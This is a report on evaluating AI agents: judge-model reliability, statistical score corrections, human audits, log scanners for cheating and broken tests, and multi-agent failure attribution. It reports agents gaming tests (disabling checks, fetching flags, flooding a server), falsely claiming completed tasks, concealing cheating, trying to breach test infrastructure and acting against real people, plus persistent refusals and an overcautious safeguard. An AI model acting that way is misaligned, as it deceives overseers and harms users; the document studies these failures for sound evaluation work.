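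Native scoring can also be wrong, because it depends on a reference solution that may contain mistakes. Xiao and Cai (2026) found such mistakes in other benchmarks, which they audited in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. Im therefore had two people label 120 episodes without seeing any scorer's verdict. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to make or withhold a write. Im chose the sample to include different patterns of disagreement between scorers, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes.

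The table compares the scorers' results with these labels. It includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger reasoning model that Im ran only on the 120 episodes. The judges in the table read complete logs, because the main experiment had shortened long ones. The percentages are weighted, and the other columns are plain counts.

| Scorer | Agreed with people on the task | Wrong write decisions caught, of 53 | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
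|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 34 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 51 | 0 | 40 |
| Rule | 76.6% | 24 | 0 | 2 |

With shortened logs, the GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11 forbidden writes, so missing text does not explain its leniency. The policy made almost no difference to its verdicts. The same policy made Sol so strict that it caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people considered correct in every respect. A test using only forbidden writes would not have revealed this excessive strictness.

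Im's definition of a forbidden write guaranteed the rule's perfect score on them. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write if people judged the write decision wrong and the agent had made a write that the task did not call for, and the rule flags every write of that kind. The 53 wrong write decisions are a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of them, fewer than Sol without the policy, though it also wrongly failed far fewer correct episodes. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to make a write and did, but got its content or timing wrong.

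### How much the study can support

The study uses human labels as its reference, but they are less reliable than that role suggests. Im and a colleague at the same company were the two annotators. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, with a kappa of 0.69, and 65% of the time on whether it had complied with policy. After meeting to clarify the criteria, they relabelled policy compliance and agreed 74% of the time, but kappa stayed at about 0.31. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. When Im repeated the analysis using only the labels on which they had agreed independently, the main findings about tasks and writes held.

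The policy compliance results are too uncertain to rank the scorers. Answering "compliant" for every episode would have matched the final labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the four original scorers did better.

The agents were also old by the time the study appeared, and all the judges came from one company. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 tau2-bench runs by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These agents passed native scoring in 82% of runs, compared with 53% in Im's study. But in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent said it had completed something it had not.

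Five judge models were poor at distinguishing these false claims from real successes. Advani measured how often each judge ranked a random false claim as more suspicious than a random success, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident language in the log made the judges more likely to believe the agent had finished, whether or not it had. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It was trained on labelled examples from this benchmark, so a company would need similar examples from its own service.

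### Rules that check the agent's actions

To use a rule like Im's, someone must first determine whether each request requires a write. Tau2-bench supplies this information with its tasks. Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request, but the type is often not enough. An airline may allow cancellation of some tickets and forbid it for others, so the rule would have to look up the ticket and apply the policy. The laboratory's purchasing agent should order €780 of pumps only after the manager has approved the request. A rule that included this condition would flag the two orders of €390.

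Checking individual actions can also reveal violations that don't show up in the final database. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 retail runs on tau2-bench. In three, the agent changed an order's items and address in the wrong sequence, but the benchmark's own scoring gave full marks because the final state was correct. In two others, the agent changed an address without first getting the customer's confirmation and also received full marks.

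Skipped checks are much more common. For runs that native scoring had passed, *PolicyGuide* (2026) checked whether the agent had looked up the information the policy requires before each write. A standard agent had skipped at least one required lookup before 25.4% of its airline writes and 47.6% of its retail writes. The outcome was still correct, perhaps because the customer happened to qualify. Similarly, if the purchasing agent orders without checking for approval on a day when the manager has approved, the laboratory suffers no harm, but the agent will eventually order without approval.

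*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found a similar gap on tau3-bench, a successor benchmark that still lacks labels for policy compliance. The researchers labelled the runs themselves and found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are small models, so stronger agents may do better.

A rule gives the same answer every time, but programmers can write it incorrectly or misread the log. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used rules to find forbidden cancellations, bookings and returns in 1,980 older tau-bench logs. The first version matched each tool call to its result by ID. Most of the logs reused IDs, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results. The researchers found the mistake only when they wrote every rule again independently and compared the labels.

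### A safeguard that saw too little of the log

Im also tried to prevent forbidden writes. Without safeguards, agents made them in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). All but two were in the airline tasks, which have more situations where the agent must refuse. In the strictest version of the safeguard, GPT-4.1 mini checked each proposed write against the policy, sent objections back to the agent, and ended the episode if the agent could not satisfy it.

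The safeguard did not significantly reduce forbidden writes for either agent in either domain. It seemed to do harm for GPT-4.1 on retail tasks. In matched episodes, the rule's verdict changed from pass without the safeguard to fail with it in 17 cases, and from fail to pass in 4, although chance could explain this difference after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The logs of two episodes show how such harm can happen. In one, the safeguard rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, but the safeguard received only the first 800 characters. In the other, the customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, but the safeguard received only the most recent messages. It objected that the customer was not authenticated, and the agent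 gave up on the request. The judge passed both episodes, although neither customer got what they were entitled to.

About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline results, so the same cut removed evidence more often in retail. Im did not rerun the experiment with the fault corrected, so it is unclear how well a safeguard with the full log would have worked.

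### Working back from the judge's score

If a judge's errors are predictable, a developer can try to correct its overall score. The weighted figures from Im's main experiment show how this works. People considered the task correctly handled in 56.8% of episodes. The GPT-4.1 mini judge's false passes made up 39.9% of all episodes and its false fails 1.8%. Out of 1,000 episodes, this gives:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
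|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the task correct | 550 | 18 | 568 |
| People judge the task failed | 399 | 33 | 432 |
| Total | 949 | 51 | 1,000 |

The judge therefore reports a success rate of about 95% when the true rate is about 57%. It detects only 33 of the 432 failures, about 8%.

Let t be the share of correct episodes that the judge passes, and f the share of failed episodes that it passes. Here t is 550/568, or 96.8%, and f is 399/432, or 92.4%. The judge's pass rate combines the two:

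observed rate = true rate × t + (1 − true rate) × f

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

With the figures above, this is (94.9 − 92.4) ÷ (96.8 − 92.4) = 2.5 ÷ 4.4, or about 57%, as it should be. But the correction magnifies small errors because it divides by the difference between t and f, only 4.4 percentage points. If the developer had measured f as 91.4%, one point too low, the estimate would be 3.5 ÷ 5.4, or about 65%. If the developer had measured f one point too high, the estimate would be about 44%.

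The 52 failed episodes in Im's sample determine f only to within about seven points. To measure it to within one point, people would have to review about 2,700 failed episodes, nearly three times as many episodes as the whole study contained. A judge that passes almost everything also makes improvement hard to detect. If an agent's true success rate rose from 57% to 80% while t and f stayed the same, the judge's score would rise only from 95% to 96%.

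The correction is much more stable for a judge that is better at telling success from failure. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol had false passes in 13.1% of episodes and false fails in 13.2%. It therefore passed about 77% of real successes (t) and about 30% of real failures (f), so a one-point error in f moves the estimate by only about one point. Sol's uncorrected score would be 56.7%, which is almost exactly right because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out, even though it was wrong about more than a quarter of the episodes. With the same values of t and f, an agent that really succeeded 80% of the time would score about 67%.

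Even with a fairly good judge, the correction may not save any human work. One of Lee and colleagues' examples uses a judge with a t of 90% and an f of 30%. If an agent succeeds half the time, their formula requires about 640 human labels, divided equally between successes and failures, to estimate its success rate to within five percentage points. People could achieve the same precision without the judge by labelling about 380 of the agent's episodes. The correction saves labour mainly when a developer can measure t and f once and reuse them for many agents.

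### Error rates borrowed from another agent

Reusing t and f is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every agent, but in the international exercise one judge did much worse on one agent's logs than on the other's.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. On a set of biology questions with known answers, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The uncorrected verdicts of a judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction made the estimate worse, and the whole interval was on the wrong side of zero. The judge distinguished Qwen's right and wrong answers moderately well, with a 38-point difference between t and f, but for Gemma the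 difference was only 9 points.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between t and f for each model before anyone relies on a corrected comparison.

A judge can make different errors on two agents even when it doesn't know which agent produced the log it is reading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) traces this problem to the logs. It cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of logs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. Longer logs probably come from harder tasks, so length may not be the cause, but judges would still miss more of the successes of an agent that produces longer logs.

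Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful short logs, 50% of successful long logs and 20% of failed logs of any length. Agents A and B both succeed 70% of the time, but 80% of A's logs are short and 80% of B's are long. The developer measures the judge on agent A and gets a t of 82% and an f of 20%. For A, the correction correctly gives 70%. For B, the real t is 58%, so the judge passes 46.6% of its logs. Correcting that with the values measured on A gives (46.6 − 20) ÷ (82 − 20), or about 43%. B seems far worse than A only because its logs are longer.

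Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error in general:

error in the estimate = [true rate × (t′ − t) + (1 − true rate) × (f′ − f)] ÷ (t − f)

Here t′ and f′ are the judge's real rates for the new agent, and t and f are the borrowed ones. In the example, the error is 0.7 × (0.58 − 0.82) ÷ 0.62, or about −27 points. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the judge can make the error larger or smaller, because it reinforces whichever verdict the judge already tends to give on each kind of log.

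In a simulation with four agents, borrowed error rates led to errors of up to 24.5 points, and the resulting ranking was wrong in all 250 attempts. Measuring the judge's error rates separately on each kind of log could fix this, but it requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated logs into 48 kinds by length, subject and number of tool calls. Even with 4,800 human labels, the corrected estimates were off by 7.7 points on average.

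### Random human audits

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of the tested agent's logs. In the 48-kind simulation, checking a random 12% of the logs reduced the average error to about two points.

The method starts from the judge's verdicts and uses the human checks to estimate how far off they are. Suppose the judge passes 950 of 1,000 logs, and the developer gives every log a 10% chance of going to a person. People read 100 logs. They find 40 that the judge passed wrongly and 2 that it failed wrongly. Each checked log stands for ten, so the developer subtracts 400 passes and adds 20:

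estimated successes = 950 − 40 ÷ 0.1 + 2 ÷ 0.1 = 570

The estimate is 57%. This calculation does not use t or f, and it makes no assumption about how the judge errs. Every log must have some chance of being checked, and the developer must know that chance, which can differ between logs. If the developer checks half of the logs that contain a write and 5% of the rest, each checked log with a write counts twice and each checked log without one counts twenty times.

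A bad judge does not bias the result, but it does not make the audit more precise either. With the judge in Im's study, 100 human checks would leave a margin of error of about ten points at best, roughly the same as using the human labels alone. Sol's verdicts, if weighted correctly, could reduce the number of human checks needed by about a fifth.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts each case's chance of being checked by a person as the audit proceeds. The method learns from earlier checks where the human verdict is hardest to predict, and sends more of those cases to people. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, it needed about 870 human labels to estimate a rate to within five points, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing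 method.

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, checking the cases where several judges disagreed worked markedly worse than checking cases picked at random. Judges can agree and all be wrong. In Im's study, the judge's two readings disagreed on fewer than 2% of episodes, while false passes made up about 40%. A developer who had people review only the logs with conflicting verdicts would have missed almost all the errors.

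Auditors may also be tempted to look at the results after each check and stop as soon as they seem clear. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow for this, because each extra look is another opportunity for random variation to produce a misleading result. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, nominal 95% intervals recalculated after every episode contained the true rates at every recalculation only 53.5% of the time. Both teams offer wider intervals that remain valid whenever the audit stops. The guarantee applies to a fixed agent and a stable mix of tasks, so a developer who updates the agent has to begin a new audit.

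Ameur and colleagues tested their method on partly simulated data and have not yet tried it with real agents and live judges. Both methods also treat the human label as correct, so more audits cannot resolve cases where reviewers disagree about what a rule means.

Random audits also often miss rare events. If 3 of 1,000 logs contain a forbidden write, a 10% audit has a 73% chance of missing all three. If the laboratory can state in advance which requests call for an order, it can apply that rule to every log with almost no effort and use random audits to estimate the failures that the rule cannot detect.

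## Reading logs to find cheating and broken tests

An agent can pass a test by copying the answer, or fail because the test was impossible to pass. Evaluators search logs for cheating and broken tests because logs often show these problems and the final score doesn't.

### Cheating in CAISI's old logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, built an AI tool to search through logs it had collected for other purposes. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and how the task works. The agent may get hold of the answer (solution contamination) or satisfy the scoring program without doing the task (grader gaming).

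CAISI searched logs from several benchmarks, including Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and CVE-Bench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, they must attack a server through one particular vulnerability. The table shows the successful cheating that CAISI confirmed.

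| Benchmark | What the agent did | Runs, by model | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up the fix in a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Caused the required damage without using the vulnerability | At least five models | 4.8% |

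In one SWE-bench run, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o sent a server endless random data until the server stopped responding. Five models each tried 498 tasks once on SWE-bench Verified. Disallowing the cheating lowers o4-mini's score by one percentage point and o3's by 0.4 points.

Unsuccessful attempts, which don't inflate scores, were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench, but the scoring system restores the originals before grading.

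### How people checked the findings

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a tool in which three models read each log, along with a list of known ways to cheat, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, after people had confirmed all the successful ones.

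Early versions deliberately flagged too much. For example, they might flag any internet search. Staff would then read the flagged logs and narrow the criteria. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the models often flagged legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles as cheating until they had the official solutions.

Reading flagged logs removes false alarms but can't reveal cases the tool missed. CAISI therefore calls its percentages lower bounds and warns against treating them as absolute claims about any model. The counts are also too small to rank models. If o4-mini and another model had cheated equally often on SWE-bench, one of them would still account for all five cases about 6% of the time.

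### A much higher count on the same benchmark

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer models on 23 of the Cybench puzzles. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. That is about 15% of all attempts, the measure used in CAISI's table, and roughly fifty times CAISI's rate.

The newer agents had dedicated web search tools, which probably explains some of the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode also used a broader definition of cheating. They counted any search that named the competition or puzzle, even if the agent didn't find a solution, and any attempt to find the flag in the agent's own test environment. An agent could therefore have a "cheated pass" on a puzzle it eventually solved honestly.

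Subtracting those passes can make a model look too weak. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, only 8 of them without cheating. When instructed not to look up the answer or read it from the test's files, it solved 20 without cheating. Each model tried each puzzle only once per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The model could evidently solve many of the puzzles it had cheated on, so rerunning the test under clear rules was the better correction.

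When a test can't be rerun, the result can depend mostly on how cheating is handled. METR (2026), which tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating would have removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

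### Failures that aren't inability

Logs can also show that a score is too low. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise with 71 hacking puzzles, described at the start, one model refused far more often than the 10% mentioned there. The institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls this model B4. The testers noticed that about 30% of B4's logs were unusually long, at around 800 messages each. In those logs, they found that 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

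The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. A pass rate that counts those refusals as failures would understate the danger if someone found a way to make the model cooperate.

### Half of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues found that the test itself was often at fault in τ-Bench Airline, the predecessor of the airline tasks in Im's study. Like those tasks, it scores conversations against an answer key. The simulated customer is also a model following instructions.

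The study uses pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent has made n attempts at a task and succeeded in c of them, the estimate for that task is:

pass^5 = number of ways to choose 5 of the c successes ÷ number of ways to choose 5 of the n attempts

With 8 successes in 10 attempts, this is 56 ÷ 252, or about 22%. The measure is strict because a customer service agent that handles the same request correctly only four times in five is unreliable.

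Thirteen agents, including ones built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average pass^5 of 20.8% on the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two models then read the logs alongside the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task themselves. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks. The average pass^5 on the other 25 was 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty ones. The original score was 48% below the corrected score of 40.0%, which is what the researchers mean by saying that the benchmark "under-elicited" performance by nearly 50%.

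In nine of the faulty tasks, the answer key contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent that followed the policy would fail. Eight tasks had errors in the database or the grading.

The remaining eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. In three of these, the researchers recorded a specific error by the customer. The customer cancelled a booking instead of requesting a certificate, confused the direction of a flight, or departed from the intended conversation and booked a new flight. An agent that properly carries out such a request fails because the outcome doesn't match the answer key.

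Occasional errors by the customer greatly lower pass^5 scores. If the customer's errors cause 20% of conversations to fail, even a perfect agent has only a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of passing all five. A reader can see from the log that the customer caused the failure, because it contains the customer's messages as well as the agent's.

The corrected score may be too high, because the researchers started from tasks that agents failed, and removing failed tasks raises an average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The 25 tasks that remain may also be easier than 50 repaired tasks would be. But a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 removed. Based on the published figures, removing only those 20 would give an average between 33% and 35%, so most of the increase doesn't depend on the five tasks that the Amazon team didn't flag.

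The logs also showed differences between models that their scores did not reflect. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### Building and checking a scanner

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for searching logs in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They call any automated search a scanner, whether it is a simple search for certain words or a model with written criteria. Their main example began when agents did unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles.

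The researchers first removed incomplete runs and put the remaining logs in a standard format, with the model, task and score attached. They then read some of the low-scoring logs and noticed agents refusing steps as too dangerous. They had started with a vague question about poor results, and now they could search the logs for refusals.

A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but models also used other words to refuse. The researchers therefore wrote a scanner that asked a model to put each log in one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) or persistent refusal. They tried it on 10 logs, then 20. The scanner model sometimes started solving the puzzle itself, so they clarified in its instructions that its job was to grade a log.

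Next, a researcher labelled 400 logs by hand to check the scanner. Two measures matter here:

precision = real cases among the flagged logs ÷ all flagged logs

recall = real cases among the flagged logs ÷ all real cases

The scanner chose the correct one of the four categories for 99.0% of logs. Its F1 score, which averages precision and recall, was 0.998 out of a possible 1. This is a good result for a fairly objective question, but the guide names the scanner model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The discrepancy matters because the guide advises validating again whenever the model changes. The researchers also used the labelled logs to improve their definition of indirect refusal, then checked the scanner against the same logs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on logs that were not used to write the criteria.

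Models make larger errors on harder questions. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that people identified, which gives a recall of 92% and a precision of 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 but also flagged 9 sound tasks. The true recall may be lower, because people checked after the models had produced an initial set. An evaluator who reported only that GPT-5 "found faults in 70% of tasks" would have misled readers, who need its precision and recall to judge that figure.

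For subjective questions, Dubois and colleagues advise using several annotators who don't know the scanner's results. The sample should include logs the scanner did not flag, which are needed to estimate its recall. They list the right sample size as an open question.

### One incident or a rate

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a search determines its burden of proof. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only one confirmed case. The scanner can raise many false alarms, because people can check them, but it should miss as few real cases as possible. To estimate how often a behavior occurs, the evaluator needs to know the rates of both false alarms and missed cases.

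Suppose 10,000 logs contain 20 cases of cheating. A scanner flags 18 of them (90%) and wrongly flags about 100 of the other logs (1%). People then read about 118 logs instead of all 10,000 and confirm 18 cases, which is a very good use of their time.

The share the scanner flags is a poor estimate of the true rate. It is 1.18%, nearly six times the true 0.2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right figure only if the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If that rate is 1% but the evaluator assumes 0.5%, the corrected estimate is about 0.76%. If they assume 1.5%, the estimate is below zero. Measuring a small false-alarm rate precisely takes many examples of content that breaks no rule, so *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) devotes most of its human checking to such content.

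The confirmed cases alone give a rate of 0.18%, which is close to the true rate only because this scanner has high recall. To confirm that recall is high, people would have to look for missed cases among the unflagged logs. If they read 300 unflagged logs and found none, nearly 100 cases could still remain, at the usual 95% confidence. They would need to read about 2,600 and find none to be confident that fewer than ten remained.

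If a scanner finds no defects, no correction to its reported rate can reveal the ones it missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, a judge reported no defects in one set of conversations where people confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula can't produce an estimate above zero, whatever the judge's recall.

A single serious incident can be enough to justify action. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The institute strengthened its systems without needing to know how often models do this. The institute's *Incident Report* describes a separate case in which staff noticed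 unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and discovered that agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The first sign came from security monitoring, so an evaluator who cares about such incidents shouldn't rely on log scanners alone.

### Better benchmarks and fallible readers

One objection to reading logs is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. Closing a loophole prevents every future use of it, while a scanner has to catch each one. Much of CAISI's response supports this objection. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, limits internet access in hacking tests, and has rewritten unclear rules.

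Better benchmarks leave less cheating for log readers to find, but testers have to know about a loophole before they can close it, and reading logs can reveal it. People reading public SWE-bench logs were able to assess how much agents had benefited from finding later fixes in the project's history. Closing one loophole can also lead agents to try another. When Kouremetis and colleagues gave their most severe warning, cases of web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but cases of agents probing their own test environment rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

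A second objection is that models do most of the reading, and they make mistakes. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, such as a search for flag files at step 200. They added a program that looked for suspicious commands, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and sent unresolved cases to a person. They did not measure the judge's error rate separately.

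Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished log is easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be useful for reading logs. This is persuasive for cases the model flags, because it can cite the message and a person can check it in minutes, but less so for cases it misses, because there is no cited message to check. The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt the incidents a scanner finds, but it does give reason to doubt a low incident rate from a scanner whose recall nobody has measured.

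Asking the target whether it cheated can't replace reading its logs. In the UK institute's 2026 tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but when asked, models described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Log readers therefore need to examine the commands an agent ran as well as its explanations.

Cost is a more practical concern. The institute's earlier study paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long logs for one kind of statement. At that price, checking all 6,390 logs for one kind of statement would cost about £2,100. A government institute can afford that, but an evaluator who wanted to check for many things would have to choose among them.

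### Correcting a score without assigning blame

Evaluators can correct a score without deciding who was at fault. CAISI's *Background* counts a run as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood or broke a rule. CAISI had not told models not to look up flags on Cybench, and it had left internet access open on SWE-bench so that agents could install software. GPT-5 may therefore have broken no stated rule when it downloaded a walkthrough.

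The pass is still poor evidence that GPT-5 can solve the puzzle. CAISI can disallow it without deciding whether to blame the model, OpenAI for how it trained the model, the people who published the solution, or CAISI's own testers.

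## Who&When: finding the responsible agent and step in a log

To prevent the next failure, a developer has to know what to fix. This is hard when several agents share the work, because one agent's mistake may show up only in another agent's output many steps later. Researchers call identifying the agent and step that caused a failure "failure attribution".

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether AI models can find the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs in which a team of agents failed to answer a real-world question. For each log, a model must name one agent and one step. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps each.

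### What makes an error decisive

The definition imagines a second run. Take a failed run, replace the mistake that agent i made at step t with a correct action, and leave everything before it unchanged. If the new run succeeds, the error was decisive:

decisive(i, t) = 1 if the original run fails and the run with step t corrected succeeds; otherwise 0

When several errors qualify, the earliest is the answer.

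Imagine that the laboratory replaces its purchasing agent with a team of three:

1. The planner reports that orders up to €1,000 need no approval. The real limit is €500.
2. The buyer relies on that figure and prepares an order for two pumps, €780 in total.
3. The checker, whose job is to compare every order with the policy, clears it without opening the policy. The order goes out.

The buyer would have asked for approval if the planner had given the right limit, and the checker would have stopped the order if it had read the policy. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the planner is held responsible because its error came first. A developer could reasonably name the checker instead, because the team included a checker to catch such mistakes.

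The definition also leaves open what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that later mistakes are fixed too, so even a harmless early slip could count as decisive. If the other agents instead carry on as they normally would, some failures have no decisive error. For example, if the buyer had also chosen a pump that didn't fit the freezer, correcting any single step would still have left a bad purchase.

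### How people labelled the logs

Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log they recorded the responsible agent and step, the reason, and whether they were certain. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or just under half an hour per log. An expert sometimes had to visit every website an agent had opened to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

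The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and they initially disagreed about roughly a fifth of these. Since only one expert labelled each log in the first round, nobody knows how often two experts would have independently chosen the same step across the whole dataset.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the logs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, more than one agent was at fault. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its answers that were counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

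For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The paper concludes that a failure often has several plausible explanations and that tests should accept more than one. However, the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than having to choose a single step.

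A more precise rule seems to improve agreement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between independent annotators on a newer dataset and reported a Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa, of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps.

### Three ways of asking a model

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with GPT-4o. In the first, the model read the whole log and named the agent and step. In the second, it received the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In the third, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The table gives the results when the model also had the correct answer to the team's original question.

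| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Halving | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the responsible agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents before choosing. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the step, but on the long logs the methods' results differed by about one log out of 58. Averaged over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for finding the step.

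Part of the weakness came from how the researchers presented the logs. With the whole-log method, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long logs rose from 6% to 24% when Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the experts' instructions.

### Fuller logs and newer methods

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. In the laboratory, such a log would show the planner reporting a limit of €1,000, but not whether it had misread the policy or correctly read an outdated copy. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When logs don't contain enough information to attribute the failure reliably.

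Chen and colleagues' own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs and includes the agents' inputs, instructions and system design. An agent that searched these full logs named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative gain for steps, which is about 13 percentage points. Early errors remained hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the log and 52% when it was in the last third.

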